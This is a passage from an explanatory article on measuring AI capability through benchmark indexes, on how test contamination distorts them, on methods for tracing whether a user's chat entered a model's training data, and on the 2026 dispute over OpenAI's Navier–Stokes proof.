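If B were the only model with scores on both tests, its two scores could not determine both the slope and the difficulty of the new test. Ho and colleagues therefore left out every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the remaining 1,324 scores, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

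The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, is at 2.65. The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year.

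Exposure in a linking model can distort the scores of later releases that had no exposure themselves. Suppose B were the only link, the new test's slope were known to be 1, and half a unit of B's result on the old test came from memory. The correct values would then be 1.5 for B, 2.5 for the new test's difficulty, and 2.5 instead of 3 for the later release. Every release compared with A through B would look half a unit too good. Using many linking models reduces this risk, unless they share the same exposure.

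Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this kind of claim, arguing that a rough test can still rank two people correctly, but comparing the sizes of gaps requires an almost exact relationship between the score, the ability measured and whatever the reader cares about. This is a good objection, because the steps are equal only under the assumed curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. It is therefore safer to use the index to judge whether one release is better than another than to judge whether progress has doubled.

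### How one inflated test moves the total

Suppose a model's capability stays at 1 from one release to the next. An index averages the capability implied by three tests, each with slope 1 and difficulty 0. The new release has learned some of the third test's answers, which inflates its result on that test by 1.5 units.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 73% (C = 1) | 73% (C = 1) | 73% (C = 1) | 1.0 |
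| New release | 73% (C = 1) | 73% (C = 1) | 92% (C = 2.5) | 1.5 |

The index rises by 1.5/3 = 0.5 with no real gain, which looks like eleven months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues fit the percentages instead of averaging the implied capabilities, which would reduce the false gain here to about 0.36. The ECI included 41 tests when Epoch AI wrote its overview. One such test would add only 0.04 to an equally weighted average of that many, so a broad index is fairly safe from a single exposed test.

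The inflated test also shows up in the gaps between actual and predicted scores. A model fitted at 1.36 should score about 80% on all three tests, but this one scores 6 points below that on two of them and 13 points above it on the third. If a release beats its predicted scores mainly on old public tests and falls short on new or sealed ones, prior exposure is a plausible reason.

Specialisation can produce the same pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on programming. OpenAI later found that Claude Opus 4.5 had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that memorisation may have contributed. But the models from OpenAI and Google had memorised parts of it too, so exposure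 does not obviously explain why Claude stood out. An unpublished programming test would help to show whether specialisation or exposure explains the result.

If exposure had inflated all three tests by 1.5 units, the model would score 92% on each. The formula has no separate term for exposure, so it would fit perfectly at a capability of 2.5, leaving no discrepancy to investigate. If every model instead gained 1.5 units on one test, the formula would fit just as well, but its estimate of that test's difficulty would be 1.5 units too low. Widely shared exposure is realistic, because many benchmarks are public and a developer that collects one from the web will probably collect others. Some developers also train deliberately for benchmarks. Epoch AI cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the index understates how far those models trail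 closed ones.

The method also uses only each benchmark's average score, which discards evidence from individual tasks. GPT-5.2's 31 suspicious successes would count as about six extra points, indistinguishable from six points earned on fair tasks.

### Revisions and rival indexes

Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are good for the developer. This limits cherry-picking but does not remove prior exposure. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch also keeps saturated tests such as GSM8K and MMLU in the calculation to extend the series back in time. Exposure to these tests can barely raise the scores of today's best models, but it could put older models in the wrong place on the scale.

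Because Epoch AI estimates everything together, a new result for one model can slightly change the score of another that nobody has retested. The method changed in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version that gives better-founded error ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that scores moved by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. It gives a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities are based on the benchmark scores as they stand, so they do not account for the possibility that one model had seen more of the tests.

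Capability estimates can also depend on how perfect scores are handled, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. No finite capability produces a perfect score under the logistic formula, so an analyst may replace 100% with a slightly lower score. On a test with slope 1 and difficulty 0, 99% corresponds to a capability of 4.6 and 99.9% to 6.9. Anyone charting a series should take all the scores from the same edition of the index.

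Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, uses a simpler method. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on a list of tests, and the company issues a new version when it changes the list. Dropping an exposed test removes its influence from the new version. But an average does not adjust for a harder list, so the company has to run older models on the new tests to keep them comparable. It cannot do this for models that have been withdrawn.

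Anthropic has its own variant of the ECI, called AECI. An online summary titled *Epoch AI* says it adapts Epoch AI's code and covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. As with FrontierMath, outsiders have to trust the developer not to train on tests it can see. The summary adds that few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so the two indexes are not directly comparable.

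Anthropic published its recent scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by its chief science officer on how laboratories might agree to slow down. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4. Anthropic tested the Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so part of the 3-point gap may come from the difference in configuration. Epoch AI scores Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, a lead of five points. Comparing Anthropic's 179.4 for Fable 5.2 with Epoch AI's 169 for GPT-6 Astra would double that lead to about ten points.

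### What a jump above the trend can show

Fable 5.2's score of 174 was an ECI record and above the recent trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is "just one data point". How much it means depends on how far earlier releases' scores were from the trend line.

One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's figures. The company drew a line through eight earlier releases that rose 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, or roughly five months ahead of the trend. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, within the usual variation.

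If the eight releases were evenly spaced, the 95% range for a ninth would extend above and below the line by about 3.1 times their typical distance from it. Mythos Preview falls outside this range if the typical distance is 1.5 points (±4.7), but inside it if the typical distance is 2 points (±6.2). A jump is more informative when several releases in a row stay above the old line, or when it also appears on tests outside the index.

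A lasting change of slope is harder to dismiss, but looking for one produces false alarms. When Ho and colleagues tried their detector on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, they found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that the rate nearly doubled that month, and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of models that reason at length before answering. The timing suggests a link, though Ho and colleagues put the break several months before those models became common.

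Even a jump well outside the noise can have several causes. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, not AI assistance, but acknowledged that it could substantiate this evidence the least in public because the details were sensitive. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump. The index does not distinguish between these explanations, and exposure to the tests could also raise it.

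Pretraining loss can narrow down which stage of training produced a gain. It measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. 机器之心 gives these figures from Kaplan's article. The losses are comparable only within each company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
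| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Kaplan uses the comparison to argue that a limit based on loss alone would not account for what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. Better pretraining can hardly explain o1's 15.5-point lead over GPT-4o, since their losses were almost equal. The remaining possible causes are reinforcement learning, longer reasoning during the test, and exposure to test material in the later stages of training. The loss and the index are not enough to separate their effects.

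## What can the developer show that outsiders cannot?

A developer has the training data, the records of how it was processed and the means to train another model, so it can investigate a suspected leak directly. If the mathematician asked OpenAI whether the September release succeeded because of her March chat, the company would have to establish three things: whether the chat, or anything made from it, was in the training data (presence), whether it changed how the model behaves (influence), and whether the model would have failed on her problem without it (necessity).

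| Question | Main evidence | What a "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Account records, searches of the training data, data lineage | The chat cannot have helped through training |
| Influence | Influence functions, retraining without the chat | The chat was there but made no measurable difference |
| Necessity | Repeated attempts by models trained without the chat | The model could have succeeded anyway, though the chat may have helped |

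Public disclosures such as the GPT-6 Astra training summary do not answer any of these questions for an individual chat.

### Was the chat in the training data?

The easiest check is the account's history, which can show whether the training setting was on when the user chatted and whether she rated a reply. If the setting was off throughout and she rated nothing, the company had no permission to use the chat, and its logs should confirm that the chat never entered the training pipeline. If the setting was on, the history shows only that the company could have used the chat.

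If OpenAI has already separated the mathematician's chat from her account, she can supply her own transcript, and the company can search the training data for the transcript's wording.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) showed in *OLMoTrace* that searching a model's training data is practical on a very large scale. They built their search tool for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it covers every stage of training, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

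The search uses an index built in advance. A program lists every position in the data and sorts the positions alphabetically by the text that follows them, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. Finding a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary by repeatedly halving the range of pages. With 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 halvings. A hundred times as much data would add only about seven more, but it would need a hundred times the storage.

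OLMoTrace uses this index to find passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the longer and more unusual passages and shows up to ten source documents for each. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds on one machine with 40 terabytes of storage. A developer could use the same kind of index to search its training data for passages from a user's chat.

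A match between a model's output and its training data does not show where the model learned something. When OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, OLMoTrace found one line of the model's working in the training data. That line calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, a calculation that appears in many textbooks. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the model's answer.

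Exact matching also fails when someone renames a variable. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage search that addresses this. An encoder model converts each piece of code into a list of numbers, with similar pieces getting similar lists, and the system picks the 100 nearest candidates. It then ranks them by how many short character strings they share with the code in question. In a test on 100,000 pieces of code with some names replaced, the search performed as well as a standard plagiarism detector on 30-token fragments and up to 5.4% better on longer ones.

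Gurioli and colleagues did not try to match code that does the same job differently, because it may generalise from many sources and have no single original. Proofs raise the same difficulty. A similar search might find the mathematician's repair if x and y had been changed to u and v, but could easily miss her inequality if a trainer had derived it by another route. The search would also return false matches, and someone who understands the mathematics would have to read them.

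Searching only the September release's own training data could still miss indirect exposure, because an earlier model could have learned from the chat and then written synthetic proofs used to train the September release. The developer therefore needs data lineage, a record of the sources used to train each release, including the outputs of earlier models. For each synthetic dataset, the record should identify the model that wrote it and include the prompts that model received. The developer can then search those prompts and that model's training data, and repeat the process for any model that wrote data used to train it.

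Dates can shorten this work. If a model's data cutoff was before 10 March, it cannot have learned from a chat on that day, so only the prompts it was given after that day need checking. Models from other companies are harder to rule out. OpenAI used third-party models to write some of GPT-6 Astra's data and presumably cannot search those models' training data.

Even an imperfect internal search is much more informative than an outside test. Suppose OpenAI's search would find the chat 95% of the time if the company had used it. If we start with a 50% suspicion that it did, an empty result would lower the probability to about 5%. The unsuccessful canary test in the earlier example lowered it only to 47%.

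### Did the chat change the model?

If the search finds the chat, the developer can try to estimate its effect. Influence functions do this without training a second model. They approximate how much worse the model would do on a given answer if one example had been left out of training:

rise in the answer's loss ≈ (1/n) × aᵀ H⁻¹ c

Loss measures how improbable a text is under the model, and n is the number of training examples. The vectors a and c are gradients, which describe how the loss on the answer (a) and the loss on the chat (c) change as each weight changes. If both losses fall when the weights move in the same direction, training on the chat probably made the answer more likely. H describes how sharply the average training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. It adjusts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each weight.

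For example, suppose a model with one weight learns to predict the average of 100 numbers, the average is 5, and one of the numbers is 15. By the same approximation, leaving out the 15 would move the prediction by (5 − 15)/100 = −0.1. Retraining on the other 99 numbers gives 485/99 ≈ 4.899, a change of about −0.101.

The approximation is less reliable for language models. It assumes that training has minimized the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. For a model with a billion weights, H would also have a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to simplify it.

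In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three such simplifications on small models by removing data and retraining. In one experiment they used Wikipedia and a list of facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For that fact, they removed the sentences that named both Warsaw and Poland, and those that named only one of the two if that name was fairly rare in the data.

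The removal lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supported well. The model lost 261 facts but gained others, partly because it was less likely to give a name removed from the data as a wrong answer to other questions. The lost facts did seem to depend on the removed sentences, so the researchers used influence functions to pick the ten most influential sentences for each one. At best, 26% of the sentences picked stated the two names together, though the best figure for one grammatical pattern was 86%.

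Some of the other sentences may have helped indirectly, so not all of them were necessarily mistakes. But a developer that used these methods on the mathematician's chat could easily credit the wrong document. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could cause unfair compensation or "unwarranted blame". Their experiments took 1,730 GPU-hours, although their largest training set was less than a thousandth the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

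Other researchers have had similar trouble. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), an ordinary keyword search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) presents a more accurate method that takes much more computation. It computes the influence function exactly by working backward through every step of training and adding up each example's contribution. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on many versions of a dataset, each missing a different random 1%. The correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the measured losses was 0.97, while existing methods' predictions were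 no better than guesses. MAGIC's accuracy fell when they removed larger shares of the data.

In practice, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the training run for each answer under study. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) presents a follow-up method meant to cover many answers at once. Because the computation depends on how much training MAGIC has to retrace, a developer could apply it to fine-tuning alone, which usually takes far less computation than pretraining. That would be reasonable for a chat used only in fine-tuning, but it would miss any effect of the same chat in pretraining. MAGIC also requires small changes to the training data to have smooth effects, and standard training often has to be modified to achieve this.

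The most direct test is to train the model again without the chat. One retraining run isn't enough, because even runs on identical data produce different models if their random starting weights or data order differ. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples from the training data of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that were each missing a different example, 2,550 runs in total. That many runs is not possible with a frontier model.

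A developer can reduce the computation needed by saving a copy of the model from just before it trained on the chat and repeating only the later steps. It could also run the experiment on small models, but a finding of no effect would then be weak evidence, because larger models generally gained more from the same material in the exposure experiments described earlier.

### Would the model have succeeded without it?

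A chat can influence a model without being necessary for a result. If it raises the chance of solving a problem from 60% to 70%, for example, the model would probably have solved the problem without it.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a chat can look unimportant when another source contains the same idea. Suppose the mathematician's inequality was in both her chat and a colleague's preprint, and the model's chance of solving her problem depended on them as follows:

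| Training data | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Neither source | 5% |
| Chat only | 30% |
| Preprint only | 30% |
| Both | 32% |

Removing either the chat or the preprint alone lowers the model's chance of success by 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 27. A developer that tested one document at a time would conclude that neither mattered much, even though the model's success depended heavily on having at least one of them. The developer should therefore remove every copy and close paraphrase together to find out whether the model needed the idea, and remove her chat but leave the preprint in to find out whether it needed her chat in particular.

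The developer can inexpensively show that a chat was not needed to solve a problem by giving the problem to an older model. The data cutoffs of that model, and of any models that wrote its synthetic data, must fall before the chat. If the older model solves the problem without looking anything up, the chat was not needed. If it fails, the newer model may have succeeded because of the chat or because it is more capable.

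### The Hacker News exchange

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had put unpublished drafts on related problems into OpenAI's Codex, had asked whether the model had trained on them and did not get an answer. OpenAI initially denied that its researchers or agents had accessed the drafts, but could not rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models, according to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026).

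In the discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, many people asked why OpenAI could not simply check. One reply came from tedsanders, an OpenAI employee who had not worked on the proof and whose comments were not an official statement. A profile on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name TedSanders also describes its owner as a member of OpenAI's technical staff.

Sanders argued that to prove the data had made no difference, OpenAI would have to work out which de-identified data came from the mathematicians, train several giant models, and have them all attempt the problem enough times to get statistically significant results. Sanders added that nobody could prove the phase of the moon had no effect either.

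Others replied that OpenAI could stop after the first step if the data had never entered training, since the data could not have affected the model and no retraining would be needed. One commenter proposed a searchable index like OLMoTrace, kept for every model in the chain so that it would also cover synthetic data. Another pointed out that the account settings might settle the question even sooner.

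Sanders was right that testing whether the chats were necessary would take a lot of computation. Suppose a model trained on the chats solved the problem in 40% of attempts and one trained without them in 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, OpenAI would need about 80 attempts with each model. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to reach their solution, so 160 attempts of that length would take about 19 months if run one after another. Running them in parallel would save time but not computation. The result would also apply only to those two models, and a fair test would need several models of each kind to average out the randomness of training.

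The critics were right that showing the chats were absent from the training data would make all this unnecessary, provided the search covered ratings, reviewers' exercises and synthetic data as well as the original text. Sanders largely accepted this, writing later that identifying the chats would take the mathematicians' cooperation and "a bit of work on our side". He also said that OpenAI had not trained on the chats if the mathematicians had opted out. Checking whether the chats were in the training data was therefore much easier than the first reply suggested.

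The comparison with the moon is valid only in that no experiment can prove an effect is exactly zero. Training on a draft adjusts the model's weights in response to that draft, whereas there is no plausible way for the moon to improve a model's mathematics. Finding the drafts in the training data would therefore have been a good reason to investigate further.

Finding the drafts in OpenAI's training data would not be enough to show that they had affected the output. Some critics overstated what it would mean, including one who argued that OpenAI would not train on documents that had no influence. Developers train on documents because a large collection improves the model, but each document need not have a noticeable effect. In the exposure experiments, a single copy often left no measurable trace.

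A commenter who said they had tracked datasets at a major AI laboratory gave a better reason for caution. Researchers there repeatedly changed datasets in their own working files, often without recording the changes, and the only guaranteed record was the list of files each training job had read. This would make it hard to trace a synthetic example back to its source, but the developer should still be able to search for the original wording, because that requires only the final files.

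### Audits and advance commitments

A user who doubts the developer has little reason to trust its report that a search found nothing. An independent auditor could run the search instead, with access to the training files, account records and data lineage. The user could also give the auditor her transcript in confidence, so she would not have to give the company an unpublished proof a second time.

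The auditor needs to know that the files are the ones the developer used for training. When training ends, the developer could publish a hash of the complete list of files and their contents. If the developer later removed a file, the hash would no longer match. A hash cannot show that the original list was complete, so the auditor would also compare the list with the training jobs' records of what they read.

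Developers have little incentive to allow this kind of access voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, refused to let the Canadian privacy regulators examine its systems. Courts have more power, and in November 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to a company letter quoted by Willison (2025). However, these records of what users and the chatbot wrote would not by themselves show what OpenAI had trained on.

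A commitment made before a project begins is easier to check than a denial made afterward. Contributors to First Proof's second round could use AI systems to discuss their problems only under zero data retention, which leaves the provider with no chats to train on. But an auditor would also have no chat logs to inspect, and would have to examine how the system handles requests in general.

A developer could instead keep the chats but promise to exclude a particular project from training. The promise should cover ratings, human review and synthetic data as well as the transcripts. The researchers could put a random string in every file, and an auditor could search the training data for it. This search would be much more sensitive than testing whether the finished model has memorized the string, although it would miss any file from which a privacy filter had removed the string.

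### The privacy cost of keeping records

Keeping a permanent link between each training example and the account it came from would be the simplest way to answer a user's question years later. But it would undo much of the benefit of de-identification, because anyone who obtained the records could see who wrote what.

Such records can also end up in court. Willison quotes an order of 13 May 2025 that required OpenAI to preserve chatbot output it would otherwise have deleted, even when a user had asked it to delete that output. OpenAI objected to a later order to hand over 20 million conversations, arguing that anyone who sued an AI company could make similar demands. The company had removed identifying details from those logs, but *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that this offers little protection because people can often trace supposedly anonymous data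 to individuals.

The developer can search its training text for a known passage without linking it to an account. As one Hacker News commenter noted, the mathematician can identify her own work, so she gives up only the privacy she chooses to. But for the search to work, the developer has to keep the training text, or at least an index of it, after she has deleted the original chat.

Storing only hashes of short passages would reduce the amount of readable text, but anyone allowed to search the records could still guess a sentence and check whether somebody had typed it. An employer could test a line from a confidential memo just as the mathematician would test a line from her proof. The developer could limit this by letting only an auditor run searches, and only for people who can show that the text is theirs.

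The developer could also attach a random number to each chat that enters the training pipeline and send the user that number as a receipt, without recording who received it. Every dataset made from the chat would carry the same number. The mathematician could later ask an auditor whether any data used to build the September release carries her number.

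## Did users' unpublished research help later models make discoveries?

In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced three discoveries that resembled unpublished work outside researchers had discussed with the companies' products. They were a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the construction of a non-sofic group, and an enzyme system similar to CRISPR. The public evidence does not show that training on the researchers' work contributed to any of the three discoveries, though it does not rule this out for the two mathematical ones.

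The same questions apply to each dispute. Did the dates and account settings allow the company to train on the user's work? How closely does the model's discovery resemble that work? Could published sources or another channel, such as gossip, explain the resemblance? What exactly did the company deny?

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

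Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (the internal friction that smooths out motion) and f is an outside force, such as stirring. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means that the fluid cannot be compressed. The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which mathematicians widely regard as a step towards the full problem.

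The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B state that singularities never form without an outside force, while versions C and D state that some smooth force can produce one. OpenAI's model proved C and D.

When a force is allowed, mathematicians can design a flow that develops a singularity, put it into the equation and calculate the force it would need. Keeping that force smooth is difficult because the equation's other terms become enormous as the fluid speeds up and must cancel almost exactly. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked for several years on such singularities, but with rough forces. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him privately, extended the approach to smooth forces. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex.

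The dates below come from a statement Buckmaster published on 7 September and OpenAI's announcement the next day. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

| Date | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | The pair obtain singularities with smooth forces for the Euler equations and a related system | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean | Buckmaster |
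| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that somebody has solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and starts work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean and speaks to Buckmaster | Both |
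| 7 September | The pair publish their Euler proof | Buckmaster |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof | OpenAI |

According to both accounts, OpenAI began its effort after word of the pair's progress had reached the company, but the accounts differ on how contact began. OpenAI says that it approached the pair after completing its project. Buckmaster says that he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI three days earlier, while the company's agents were still working, and that the mathematician replied the same day, asking for details so that they could avoid competing. In the email as he quotes it, Buckmaster mentions work "in this area" but names no equation or method, so the email could not have passed on the pair's idea.

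Based on the dates, OpenAI's new model could have trained on the pair's drafts. OpenAI began training it 13 days after their breakthrough and moved its agents to a further-trained version during the effort. The announcement gives no data cutoff, and the 6 August date in GPT-6 Astra's training summary doesn't apply to the new model, which is later and much more capable. Using that date would wrongly rule out training on the drafts from 15 August. The pair had also been working for most of a year, so many of their drafts were old enough to have reached Astra as well.

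Neither account gives the pair's data settings. Buckmaster says he pays for his group's tools from his own research funds, but he could be paying for a personal plan, where OpenAI trains on chats by default, or a business or API account, where it does not. If the pair's settings had excluded all their sessions from training, OpenAI could have largely ended the argument by saying so.

The more someone uses a chatbot, the more likely it is that the company trained on at least one of their chats. At the rate assumed earlier, one chat in every 1,000, a pair with 300 sessions would have a 26% chance that the company used at least one of them, but only a 0.1% chance that it used the particular session containing the decisive idea. Likewise, many people have probably asked a chatbot to help with the famous Navier–Stokes problem, so a company that trains on chats may well have some failed attempts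 in its data, but those would be of little use to a later model.

A Codex session could also help a later model that never learned to reproduce the session's text. A developer can turn a user's project into a practice task for reinforcement learning. For example, the model could be asked to prove a lemma (an intermediate result) from the project, with Lean checking the answer. The model might then learn the technique without seeing the user's proof. Neither account contains evidence that OpenAI did this with the pair's drafts.

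#### How similar were the proofs?

Buckmaster writes that the word "forced" was a red flag when he heard OpenAI describe its result. He knew of almost nobody else pursuing that route, and he did not think a model would find it in a few days from the problem statement alone.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the official problem allows a force in versions C and D. OpenAI says it gave versions A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The agents could also read a cached copy of the internet, which probably included the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* credits those two with developing the approach the model used, and Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea behind his work. The model could therefore have found the general approach in public sources.

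The step from rough to smooth forces is more informative, because the pair had not published it. A mathematician trying to trace where OpenAI's proof came from should compare how the proof and the pair's drafts keep the force smooth. The drafts on "hypo-dissipative" Navier–Stokes, a version with weaker viscosity, deserve particular attention because they were probably the pair's closest work to the prize problem. The pair believed they had found a singularity in this version too, but had not finished verifying it in Lean when they published their other results.

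OpenAI argues that the proofs differ significantly, and for the Euler equations it has a good case. The pair used a smooth force to produce a singularity, while OpenAI's agents produced one with no force. Other things being equal, that is a stronger result, since a force of zero is also smooth. Buckmaster wrote only that the pair's unfinished work suggested a path to the unforced result. The drafts contained no complete proof for the agents to copy, though a model might have learned a useful technique from them.

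The case is weaker for Navier–Stokes itself. After a press briefing by Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, Scientific American reported that the company's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. We would expect this similarity if the model had learned from the drafts, but also if both sides had built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

Another innocent explanation is that two related models could approach a problem in similar ways even if neither had trained on Buckmaster and Alpöge's sessions. The pair used models to help write their proofs, and one of those they used most was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 models to write some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, and may have done the same for the newer model. To tell this apart from exposure, an investigator would need to know which ideas in the drafts came from the people and which from the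 model.

#### The rumour and the size of the search

The rumour's influence is better documented than that of the drafts, since OpenAI says the rumour and the new model's strong performance prompted the effort. A rumour that somebody has solved a problem can be useful even if it contains no mathematics, because it suggests that a search will succeed. Willison compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw can be enough to make someone set agents looking for it.

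The rumour may have been more specific than that. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that somebody had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. OpenAI says the rumour led it to believe the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, and that it learned only when they spoke that the result concerned the forced Euler equations. If that is right, the rumour did not include the pair's actual result. But if anyone had mentioned smooth forces, that could have helped OpenAI more than a draft among trillions of tokens of training data.

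The size of the search is the best reason to think the model did not need the drafts. OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents work on the Euler equations for about 50 hours. When they succeeded, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others. The group that found the solution had around 10,000 agents working at once. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems combined. Willison calculates that the 300 billion would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million.

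A search that large could plausibly have found how to keep the force smooth. Its size does not prove that the discovery was independent, because a model that had already learned the right technique would have needed the same agents and might only have finished sooner.

GPT-6 Astra could serve as the older model in a partial test of whether the proof required the pair's drafts, because its training data ended nine days before their breakthrough. If a similar number of Astra agents could prove the result using only a copy of the internet from before 7 September, the proof did not require the drafts from 15 August or later. The test would be expensive, and it would not cover the pair's older drafts.

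People may have helped as well. Buckmaster says OpenAI at first told him its model had simply received the problem statement, and that he learned during the call that a whole team had been working on it. In its announcement, OpenAI describes several human decisions, including choosing easier problems and moving from Euler to Navier–Stokes, and says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results. The complete prompts would show whether a person ever suggested how to construct the force, and OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see all of them. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, argues that mathematicians should demand more, including public documentation of the agents, the training data, the prompts and their dates.

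#### What OpenAI denied

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it, and that nobody accessed "specific user data" to solve the problem. It could not rule out that training on de-identified data helped, though it considered this unlikely. Bubeck's denial at the briefing concerned prompting rather than training: "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models."

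These statements are consistent, because an agent that never opened a user's file could still have learned from it if the file had been in its training data. Buckmaster says that when he asked OpenAI about this possibility, it told him only that the model did not look up user data.

Buckmaster writes that he does not know whether OpenAI used the drafts, that he has not seen its proof and that he is not accusing anyone. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations.

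The published papers, the rumour and the size of the search are together enough to explain OpenAI's result. The only evidence that the drafts contributed is that they could have entered the training data and that they share a method with the result. This would justify searching the data for them, which OpenAI can do with the pair's help, but it does not make it likely that they contributed.

### The non-sofic group

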